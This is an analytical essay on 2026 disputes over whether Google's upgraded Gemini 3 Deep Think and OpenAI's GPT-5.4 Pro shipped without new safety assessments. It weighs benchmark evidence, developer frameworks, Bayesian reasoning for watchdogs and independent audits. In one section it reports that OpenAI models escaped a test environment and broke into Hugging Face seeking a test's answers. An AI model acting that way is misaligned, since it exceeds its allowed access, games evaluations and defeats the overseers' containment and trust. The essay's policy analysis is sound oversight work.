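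## Two disputes of 2026: Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro models

Google and OpenAI each sell a product that uses extra test-time compute on hard problems. Google offers it as a setting called Deep Think, and OpenAI marks it by adding "Pro" to a model's name. In February and March 2026, critics objected that both companies had released powerful versions of these products without a new safety report. The critics couldn't tell at first whether each product was a new model or an existing one using more computation per answer.

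### Seven days in February

Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google announced Gemini 3 Pro and the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think in November 2025, but held Deep Think back because it wanted "extra time for safety evaluations" (9to5Google, 2025). Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers did.

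Subscribers got Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 December. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reports a score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar logic puzzles. Subscribers selected Gemini 3 Pro in the app's model menu before switching on Deep Think, so there was little doubt that it ran on that model.

On 12 February 2026 Google released what it called a major upgrade to Deep Think. Its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation had verified. Google AI Ultra subscribers, who paid $250 a month, could use the upgrade that day, and Google also gave selected researchers and companies API access. The announcement doesn't name the underlying model or include any safety results, and neither does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which explains how the company ran the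 benchmarks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode asked publicly whether he had missed a system card. The Midas Project asked Google a similar question, and Gallagher describes the replies. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google then corrected itself, saying that its framework hadn't required another assessment, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

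Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, users apparently had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

### Did Deep Think have new weights?

The Midas Project compared Deep Think's 84.6% with the 31.1% that Gemini 3 Pro had scored without Deep Think. That 53.5-point difference combines the effect of the Deep Think setting with the effect of any new model. The December version of Deep Think is a better baseline. The gain over it is 39.5 points, which is still far too large to be chance. This comparison is imperfect because Google said that the December score involved code execution but didn't say whether the February one did.

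Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6%, if the February upgrade ran on it |

On these figures, switching to the new model added 46 points without Deep Think and 39.5 points with it. Deep Think added 14 points to the old model's score and 7.5 to the new one's. So if the February score belongs in the bottom row, most of the jump came from the new model.

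The odds of solving a puzzle, meaning the share solved divided by the share failed, give a rough check on that. In December, Deep Think raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31.1% to 45.1%, which multiplied its odds by about 1.8, from 0.45 to 0.82. If the February upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think multiplied that model's odds by about 1.6, a similar effect. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google had increased Deep Think's multiplier from about 1.8 to 12 in ten weeks.

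Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain such an improvement. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists results on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task and a preview of Deep Think scored 87.5% at a presumed $44.26. Deep Think therefore cost about 90 times as much and multiplied the odds of solving a puzzle by 2.3. If each ninetyfold increase in spending had the same effect, multiplying the odds by 12 would take nearly three such increases, which would bring the cost to hundreds of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

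This extrapolation is crude because the two sets of puzzles differ, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some of its costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. Google might also have found a much more efficient way to combine parallel attempts. But no reasonable correction to the prices would make brute force affordable in a $250 subscription.

Google's own announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is better evidence than any of this arithmetic. It mentions the previous week's Deep Think update and introduces 3.1 Pro as "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a newsletter article on the release, also calls 3.1 Pro the basis of Deep Think's recent gains.

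Some press reports described the relationship the other way round. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) calls Deep Think the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro, and VentureBeat reported that 3.1 Pro incorporated techniques from the Deep Think series. The accounts could all be true if Google used what it learned from the old Deep Think to train 3.1 Pro and then ran the new Deep Think on that model.

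The card for 3.1 Pro doesn't mention the 12 February upgrade. In it, Google describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro, which might explain why a spokesperson thought Deep Think ran on the older model. The unchanged knowledge cutoff would have supported the same mistake.

The Midas Project was therefore very probably right that Deep Think had new weights. Those weights may not have been exactly the ones Google released a week later, since it could have used an earlier checkpoint. "Unannounced" is also slightly misleading, because Google had advertised the upgraded product heavily and only left out any mention of the model behind it.

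### Did Google have to reassess it?

Version 3.0 of Google's framework was in force at the time, according to the dates Google DeepMind lists. If 3.1 Pro counted as a new frontier model, it needed a risk assessment before its first external deployment, which was probably on 12 February. If it counted as a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, it needed one only if it met the trigger for later versions.

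One condition in that trigger is a "material" increase in performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company checks for one. Google runs automated benchmarks on candidate versions, for example after a round of post-training, covering general capability, coding, reasoning and several other areas. It uses the results to decide whether a model needs more tests for dangerous capabilities. A critic can therefore reasonably cite a score on logic puzzles, since general performance counts at least as a warning sign.

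The same report contains an example of a change that Google considered immaterial. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk tests on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Its benchmarks showed no material difference between that version and the final one, so it applied the results to both after a limited number of extra tests as a precaution. This argument depends on the two versions performing alike, so it would be hard to make for the February upgrade.

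The gains were uneven, however. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that Deep Think scored 81.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0%. Someone who looked only at that test could have concluded that little had changed. But on Codeforces, a programming competition, the rating rose from 2,512 to 3,455, a gap at which the stronger player should win more than 99% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the score rose from 41.0% for the December version to 48.4%.

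Google had set a precedent six months earlier, in August 2025, when it published a separate card with full evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 21.6% for 2.5 Pro and 34.8% for Deep Think, a gain of 13 points, compared with 7 points between the December and February versions. Google could cite the smaller gain to argue that the February upgrade was less exceptional, but the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and Codeforces are strong evidence against that.

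Google's claim that its framework required nothing new is therefore weak. Its card for 3.1 Pro reports that the model "significantly outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks. "Significant" and "material" aren't identical, but it would be odd for a company to announce a significant improvement and then deny in a dispute that it was material. The card also reports a full evaluation under the framework, but this doesn't prove that the trigger applied, because Google also evaluates models at fixed intervals, and nearly three months had passed since the Gemini 3 Pro report.

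### Did Google skip the assessment?

The claim that Google skipped the assessment has much less support. The card of 19 February describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", parts of which would have been difficult to complete in a week. It includes a measure of whether conversations with the model change people's beliefs, which for Gemini 3 Pro had required a study with 610 participants. Experts probably also needed some time to judge the results on biological and chemical weapons. So Google probably started the evaluation before 12 February and may have finished it by then. That would fit its statement that it had run additional tests, although the card doesn't give their dates.

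The results show why the old evaluation was a poor substitute. In November, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February, it described the information from 3.1 Pro with Deep Think as "highly accurate and actionable". The newer model still left out too much at critical stages to reach the level of help Google considers dangerous. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's ability to work out facts about its own setting) that no earlier model had solved consistently.

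Neither model reached a critical level, but readers who relied on the November report during those seven days would have had outdated information about what Deep Think could do.

The delay might matter more under California law. If Google first deployed 3.1 Pro on 12 February and the model was a substantial modification, the report that SB 53 requires by the day of release was a week late. Google could dispute both conditions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has no separate compliance framework, so the wording of its main framework could be decisive. It also says the revision makes it easier to understand when Google reassesses new versions.

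Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still lists a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Deep Think among the Gemini 3 models. Someone looking for the February upgrade's safety results has to know that they are in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

The dispute about OpenAI began when two researchers evaluating another company's model tried to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 run the tests, and it mistakenly used GPT-5.2 Pro instead, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they had expected. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Opus 4.6 did with tools.

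When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare with theirs, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. OpenAI then released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only the Thinking version. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, and that OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations they could find.

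They supported the claim about danger with general benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. From these results they expected it to lead on a virology test too. This is plausible, but there is reason for caution because Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on LAB-Bench yet showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

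The LAB-Bench run is also less informative than it sounds. Mahajan and the co-author don't give a score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so readers can't tell how much the Pro version added. Google regards the knowledge covered by such multiple-choice biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI filters requests to its models about weapons.

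Their title also overstates their evidence. They established that OpenAI had published no safety evaluations of the Pro versions, but acknowledged that it might have tested them internally. They said they would bet significant money that it hadn't run anything as thorough as the tests in the Thinking card.

### The correction

Readers soon pointed out that the practice was older than the post suggested. OpenAI hadn't published a card for o3-pro in June 2025 either, and others had complained about it then. A commenter explained that a Pro model probably uses the same weights as the ordinary one, with scaffolding that produces several chains of reasoning and selects the best. The authors added a prominent correction saying that they now thought Pro models were "probably just fancy scaffolding" on top of the Thinking models, and that they should have investigated this before publishing.

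The commenter also said that OpenAI considered the existing card enough for o3-pro. On this reasoning, the safety checks on the underlying model should establish that it is safe to deploy even if someone puts malicious scaffolding around it, so scaffolding that OpenAI adds itself can't make it unsafe. According to the commenter, OpenAI hasn't explicitly repeated this argument for later Pro models, although its documentation implies it.

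But OpenAI hadn't always relied on that argument. Mahajan and the co-author learned from the same discussion that the GPT-5 system card reported separate biology tests of the Pro version. OpenAI ran them because parallel computation can raise scores on some evaluations and because the Thinking version was already near the High threshold in biology. OpenAI thus accepted that a model just below a threshold might cross it when given more computation.

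OpenAI said it "chose" to run this test, so the test doesn't establish a rule for later models. The same reasons also may not have applied to GPT-5.4. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If it treated GPT-5.4 the same way, the Pro version couldn't cross the High threshold, because the model was already above it. A separate test would have mattered mainly if GPT-5.4 was close to the Critical level.

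The paper kept its recommendations after the correction. It pointed out that OpenAI charges much more for Pro, lists it as a separate model in the API and presents it in announcements as the stronger product. The higher price reflects computation, so it doesn't prove greater ability. OpenAI's position is still awkward, because its framework covers every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally. OpenAI prices GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model, but can omit a separate card only if Pro is the same model for safety purposes.

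### Weights or the whole system?

Both disputes raise the question of whether a safety assessment applies only to a set of weights or to the whole system that customers use, including the scaffolding and the computation allowed per answer. If it applies only to the weights, only further training would make it out of date. The EU's code fits the broader reading, because it lists additional computation as a possible reason to update a report. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks are more open to interpretation.

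Even on the narrower reading, Google had a problem in February, because Deep Think's weights had probably changed. Google's first reply would have been a good defence only if Deep Think had still been running on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's defence depends entirely on either the narrower reading or its claim that the original tests already allowed for strong scaffolding.

That claim can be true for some dangers but not others. Suppose Larch 4 solves a difficult problem on one attempt in five. Ten independent attempts then have an 89% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone breaking into a computer can see which attempt worked, so they can reach 89% with the ordinary model by trying ten times. Someone asking a difficult biology question usually can't tell which of ten answers is right. Choosing one at random gives them a 20% chance of success, while a Pro version that is good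 at recognising correct answers could come much closer to 89%.

A developer's tests may or may not account for this. In its hacking tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so running several attempts in parallel would add little to the score. In its multiple-choice biology tests, it reported the overall share of correct answers, which could rise if the model got better at selecting among its attempts.

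Google's results are consistent with that difference. In its cybersecurity tests of 3.1 Pro, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary setting once Google accounted for the cost of computation, and showed no sign of greater capability even with a large budget. In 2025, however, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first Gemini model to reach Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at which Google looks more closely at whether a model has reached a critical level.

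Google couldn't at first rule out that 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, so it added safeguards before release. Later analysis confirmed that it hadn't. The results for 2.5 Pro would have been a poor guide to Deep Think's. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of test-time compute, though, because Google DeepMind had also given Deep Think extra reinforcement learning and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

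Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, partly defended the narrower approach during the argument over Deep Think, when people still believed that only the scaffolding had changed. He argued that customers could already go far beyond Deep Think by building systems that used even more computation. Instead of testing each new setting, he thought, developers should measure how a model's capability grows with spending, for instance by estimating what it could do with $1,000 of computation and very good scaffolding. If Google had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, Brown thought, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't have changed the risk much, apart from making good scaffolding easier for casual users to get.

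Brown's proposal is better than testing a model at its ordinary setting and assuming the result covers every later product. But convenience also matters, because many people who could misuse a model don't have the skill to build good scaffolding, and a Pro version provides that scaffolding for the price of a subscription. Customers also can't reproduce OpenAI's system exactly, because the API hides the model's reasoning, which the system may use to choose between answers.

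Outsiders can still measure roughly how much a Pro version adds. The commenter who explained OpenAI's reasoning suggested querying the ordinary model many times, asking for a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and having a model choose the best response. A tester could compare this home-made version of Pro with the ordinary model and the real Pro on the same questions. If the home-made version matched Pro, customers could have had most of Pro's capability before OpenAI released it. If Pro did much better, especially in biology, tests of the ordinary model would be weak evidence that Pro is safe.

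Developers could make this easier by publishing the largest computing budget they used in each safety test and how they selected the final answer. The old assessment could then cover a new setting within those limits, but a setting that exceeded them would need new tests even if the weights were identical.

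## How often such inferences are right

Outsiders have now made enough claims about model updates to compare some of them with what came out later. In the table, "right" means the developer or host confirmed the claim, and "probably" means the evidence favors one answer but is not conclusive.

| Claim | About | What later became known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had changed (April 2025) | Change | OpenAI confirmed a training update and withdrew it | Right |
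| Claude's answers had got worse (August 2025) | Change | Anthropic confirmed three bugs | Right |
| Models hosted by Parasail and Together AI had changed | Change | The hosts' own accounts matched | Right |
| Dozens of other hosted models had changed or didn't match the original weights | Change | The hosts explained little | Mostly unresolved |
| GPT-4 had lost its ability to recognise primes (2023) | Kind of change | Its default answer had switched, though a fairer test also showed a decline | Partly right |
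| The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was a smaller model | Kind of change | Nothing that settles it | Unresolved |
| OpenAI swapped o3 for a weaker model when it cut the price | Kind of change | A retest found no difference, and OpenAI denied it | Probably wrong |
| o3 was GPT-4.1 with reasoning added | Kind of change | Nothing that settles it | Unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4.7 had a new base model, judging by its tokenizer | Kind of change | Anthropic confirmed only the new tokenizer | Unresolved |
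| GPT-5.2 had a new base model, judging by its knowledge cutoff | Kind of change | OpenAI stated that it doesn't modify a prior model | Probably right |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.4 shared one base model | Kind of change | OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.2 contradicts this | Probably wrong |
| The upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think ran on a new model | Kind of change | Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro the core behind it | Right |
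| Google's framework required a new assessment of Deep Think | Rules | Google disagreed, despite large gains | Unresolved |
| Google hadn't assessed the upgraded Deep Think | Rules | A full evaluation appeared a week later | Probably wrong |
| Google broke a promise to publish safety reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rules | The card was late, but Google said it had run the tests | Partly right |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without safety tests | Rules | It published none, but Pro is probably the tested model with more computation | Partly right |
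| OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex | Rules | The two sides still read the passage differently | Unresolved |
| OpenAI left promised risk tiers out of two system cards | Rules | The tiers are absent, but OpenAI says it complies with the law | Partly right |
| Anthropic published its risk discussion of Mythos Preview too late | Rules | Readers disagree about what "publicly deploy" means | Unresolved |
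| OpenAI's models had reached its Critical threshold by July 2026 | Rules | OpenAI gave that rating to a later release, GPT-6 Astra | Unresolved |

This sample is too small to give a success rate and is skewed towards cases that drew attention. It omits suspicions that people dropped before publishing and updates that nobody noticed. Some rows also overlap, since three concern Deep Think and two depend on the same sentence from OpenAI. The table leaves out the clearest confirmed breach of a reassessment deadline, when Anthropic finished evaluations three days late in 2024, because Anthropic reported it and no outsider had inferred it.

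Claims that something had changed have been confirmed more often than claims that a company had broken a rule, none of which has been fully confirmed. The difference may owe as much to companies' incentives as to their critics' accuracy. Admitting to a bug does a company little harm, but admitting that it broke its framework could bring a fine, so a lack of confirmation doesn't mean a claim is probably wrong. Promises with a public deadline are much easier to check. For example, Gallagher notes that xAI published its first reasonably complete framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline.

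Sometimes the company doesn't know the answer either. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) adds in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability on which its defence depended. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Even someone with all of OpenAI's files might be unable to settle whether the model had this ability. The public may also not learn of an official answer, because the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

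### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by publishing its discussion of Mythos Preview's risks too late. That version required Anthropic to publish a risk discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations the model for defensive security work. But Anthropic said in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving the model to a limited group counts as public deployment, the earlier release counted too, and the discussion was weeks late.

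Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to infer the size of the change. Nobody doubted that Anthropic had assessed the model, either. The disagreement is over the word "publicly". One commenter thought it naturally meant that any member of the public could use the model, in which case Anthropic had no obligation yet. But Anthropic cited the rule in its system card when it explained its release decisions. The commenter suggested that the passage might be left over from an older card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. That is possible, but the critic's reading fits Anthropic's own words better.

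The same post makes a weaker accusation about internal use. Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that a model in use inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published, but the 30 days ran from the determination, for which the policy set no deadline. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for an opinion, found a strong case for a violation, while the post itself calls the question "iffy".

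The other late entry in the table is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that several experts thought the models had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't say whether the models had met the definition and promised a technical report.

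Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed with the experts but pointed out a weakness in the argument. The definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, so the critics were at least right that its models were close to the threshold, although the rating doesn't establish what the July models could do.

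Johnston also used the attack to renew his complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, since models that reportedly operated for days without direction seem to have long-range autonomy. The attack is a good reason to ask what safeguards OpenAI had in July, but it is poor evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the attack involved newer models and the older one may not have been able to do the same.

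### Combining several signals

An outsider usually has several weak signals and has to decide how much they prove together. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the signals = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

A signal's likelihood ratio is how often it appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false.

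Suppose a watchdog thinks that 20% of updates by Larch, the imaginary company, meet Larch's reassessment trigger. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Larch then releases an update with a large gain in coding. Suppose gains that large appear in 50% of the updates that meet the trigger and in 10% of those that don't, a ratio of 5. The update also has a large gain in mathematics, which appears in 60% and 20% of cases, a ratio of 3. If the two signals are independent, the odds become

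0.25 × 5 × 3 = 3.75

and the probability that the update met the trigger is 3.75/4.75, or 79%.

But models that improve at coding usually improve at mathematics too. The watchdog should therefore look only at updates that show the coding gain, and count how often they also show the mathematics gain. Suppose 90% of those that meet the trigger do, and 75% of the rest. The second ratio is then 1.2 instead of 3, and the odds are 0.25 × 5 × 1.2 = 1.5. The second signal therefore raises the probability only from 56% to 60%.

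Signals about real models often share a cause in this way. A lower price and a higher speed may both come from new chips. Two articles that give the same account of a model's origins may both rely on one rumour. That is a reason not to count the reports of a single base model behind GPT-5.1 to 5.4 as separate evidence.

The starting probability matters as much as the signals. If only 5% of Larch's updates meet the trigger, the same two independent signals raise the probability to 44% instead of 79%. A watchdog that investigates every minor release should therefore demand stronger evidence than one that looks only at new flagships.

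The watchdog's 79% is only the probability that an assessment was due. If Larch skips one in ten of the assessments it is required to do, the probability of a breach is 0.79 × 0.1, or about 8%. If it skips half of them, the probability is just under 40%. The skip rate is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody outside a real company knows how often it skips assessments.

Suppose Larch also publishes no safety report on release day. When it completes a triggered assessment, it publishes by release day 80% of the time. When no assessment was due, it publishes something anyway 10% of the time. The watchdog can now calculate how likely each explanation for the missing report is.

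| Explanation | Probability before release day | Chance of no report | Product | Probability given no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment due and skipped | 7.9% | 100% | 7.9% | 19% |
| Assessment due and completed | 71.1% | 20% | 14.2% | 35% |
| No assessment due | 21.1% | 90% | 18.9% | 46% |

The missing report raises the probability of a breach from 8% to 19%. But it also lowers the probability that an assessment was due, from 79% to 54%, because Larch usually publishes nothing when no assessment is due. A missing report therefore doesn't prove that the company ignored its own trigger.

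### What mistakes cost

A false accusation can damage a company's reputation and start a legal dispute. If Larch responds to public pressure by repeating trials with human participants on an unchanged model, its safety team also has less time to test the next model, which may be different. The accuser loses credibility and may not be believed when a later suspicion is right.

Accusations may also discourage companies from publishing. When Deep Think's upgrade appeared without safety results, Nathan Calvin of Encode warned of bad incentives if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that publish nothing "get a free pass" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*). In the Mythos dispute, the critic learned from Anthropic's own documents when the model went into internal use, that partners had it early, and that Anthropic considered it significantly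 more capable. A company that had disclosed none of this would have been much harder to accuse.

The opposite mistake is to miss an update that made a model dangerous. A skipped assessment can leave a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one, and people may use it for months before anyone finds out. The public, who had no say in the release, then bears the harm.

A rough calculation shows how these costs affect the decision to accuse. Count the harm of a false accusation as 1 and the harm of staying silent about a real breach as M. If an accusation would put a real breach right, it is worth making only when

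p × M > 1 − p

where p is the probability of a breach. At 8%, M has to be about 12. At 19%, it has to be about 4. A breach that hid a model able to help build a biological weapon would easily exceed either figure, but most skipped assessments would probably have found nothing alarming.

Evidence that is far too weak to justify an accusation can still justify a less harmful response, such as publicly asking Larch what it tested. If asking does a twentieth of the harm of a false accusation, then at 8% it is worth doing even if M is only 0.6.

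### Publishing early or waiting

The Midas Project and Calvin both raise concerns publicly soon after a release. One good argument for this is that companies sometimes give better answers when pressed. Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model covered Deep Think, and mentioned additional safety tests only when asked again. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

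Waiting can also mean that nobody raises the issue. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025, and the first model that seemed to outclass it appeared eight weeks later. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* estimates that for at least two months the best available model for biology tasks with both helpful and harmful uses had no published safety evaluations, and that the safety community largely ignored this. Its authors were embarrassed to have noticed so late, and they recommend that more people outside the companies read system cards in full within days of release.

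The same post is also the best argument for checking first. It had to be corrected after a reader explained what Pro models probably are, with an apology for not searching harder for earlier discussion. The title still makes the stronger claim.

News reports can cause the same problem. After Fortune reported the Midas Project's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, it changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's denial higher in the story. Nolan's article includes a note about both changes, dated the day the article was published. Readers who saw only the first version may never have learned of the changes.

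After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would publish its findings once its review was complete, and it released a technical report in August. Outsiders who waited for the report had much better evidence about the attack. But companies prefer critics to wait, and they can use a review to postpone an awkward question. Outsiders had good reason to wait only because OpenAI had promised to publish its findings.

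Mowshowitz's comments on Deep Think suggest a way to publish early without relying on a guess about what changed. He first believed, wrongly, that Google had only added better scaffolding to Gemini 3 Pro. But he argued that if users could already build scaffolding as good as Google's, the company should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with it from the start, and if they couldn't, the new scaffolding needed its own tests. Either way, Google owed the public a test of the system people were using. That conclusion still held when Deep Think turned out to have a new model underneath.

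On balance, outsiders should publish their observations and questions straight away, along with any innocent explanations. Before calling something a violation, they should ask the company about the specific rule and search for earlier discussion of the same practice. A few days' delay does little harm, because the public already has the observation.

### Who could confirm a suspicion

Most of the unresolved claims in the table need evidence from inside a company, and few companies have anyone independent who could supply it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they studied a score of zero on involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticizes some frameworks for lacking genuinely independent audits, although it credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

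Independent testing after release already happens, but it is patchy. ARC Prize retested o3, for example, and organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute publish results for some models. The GPT-5.4 Pro post proposes a more regular service, run by a team of one to three people at an existing organisation. The team would keep a set of tests for biology, hacking and misbehaviour ready, then run them and publish a report whenever a major model appears without a substantial system card. The post mentions ongoing work to help evaluate Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, along these lines. It names cost as the main obstacle but suggests that funders would be interested, and it reports early interest from people in policy and technical circles.

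An outside team could show how much an update had changed the model and whether the update was dangerous, but not whether the developer had run its own assessment. Filters that block requests about weapons would also limit the team's biology tests, since outsiders can measure only what the filtered product will answer. One reader also objected that safety tests are capability tests too, and that outsiders might be doing unpaid work for the US military.

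A third-party reviewer under Anthropic's policy could establish when Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview posed significant new risks, which would settle the argument about the 30 days. But Anthropic promises only to commission the review, not to publish the findings. Some outside review has evidently taken place, because AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, mentions one that Anthropic carried out with METR under the policy. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy listed no findings from a third-party procedural review.

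Anthropic's separate external review of its Risk Reports would be more open. The company asks reviewers to publish a written report, and they may criticise its conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the full review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. GovAI calls the "highly capable" condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, which may be private.

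Employees could confirm a breach before any scheduled review does. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

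Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could check an assessment while it was under way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge binds Google, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has let an evaluator start work, or how much an evaluator could publish without permission.

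METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, is an encouraging precedent. It included details of the messages OpenAI's agents had exchanged, which no outsider could have inferred from the product. But the attack was notorious, and an evaluator who found that a company had skipped the tests for a routine update would have much less public pressure behind a request to publish.

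State law offers little confirmation so far. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an independent auditor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so none of the claims in the table have been tested under it. A state could make audits useful to outsiders without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets. For each update, the auditor could state which version the company had assessed, when it finished the assessment, and whether it had decided that its trigger applied.
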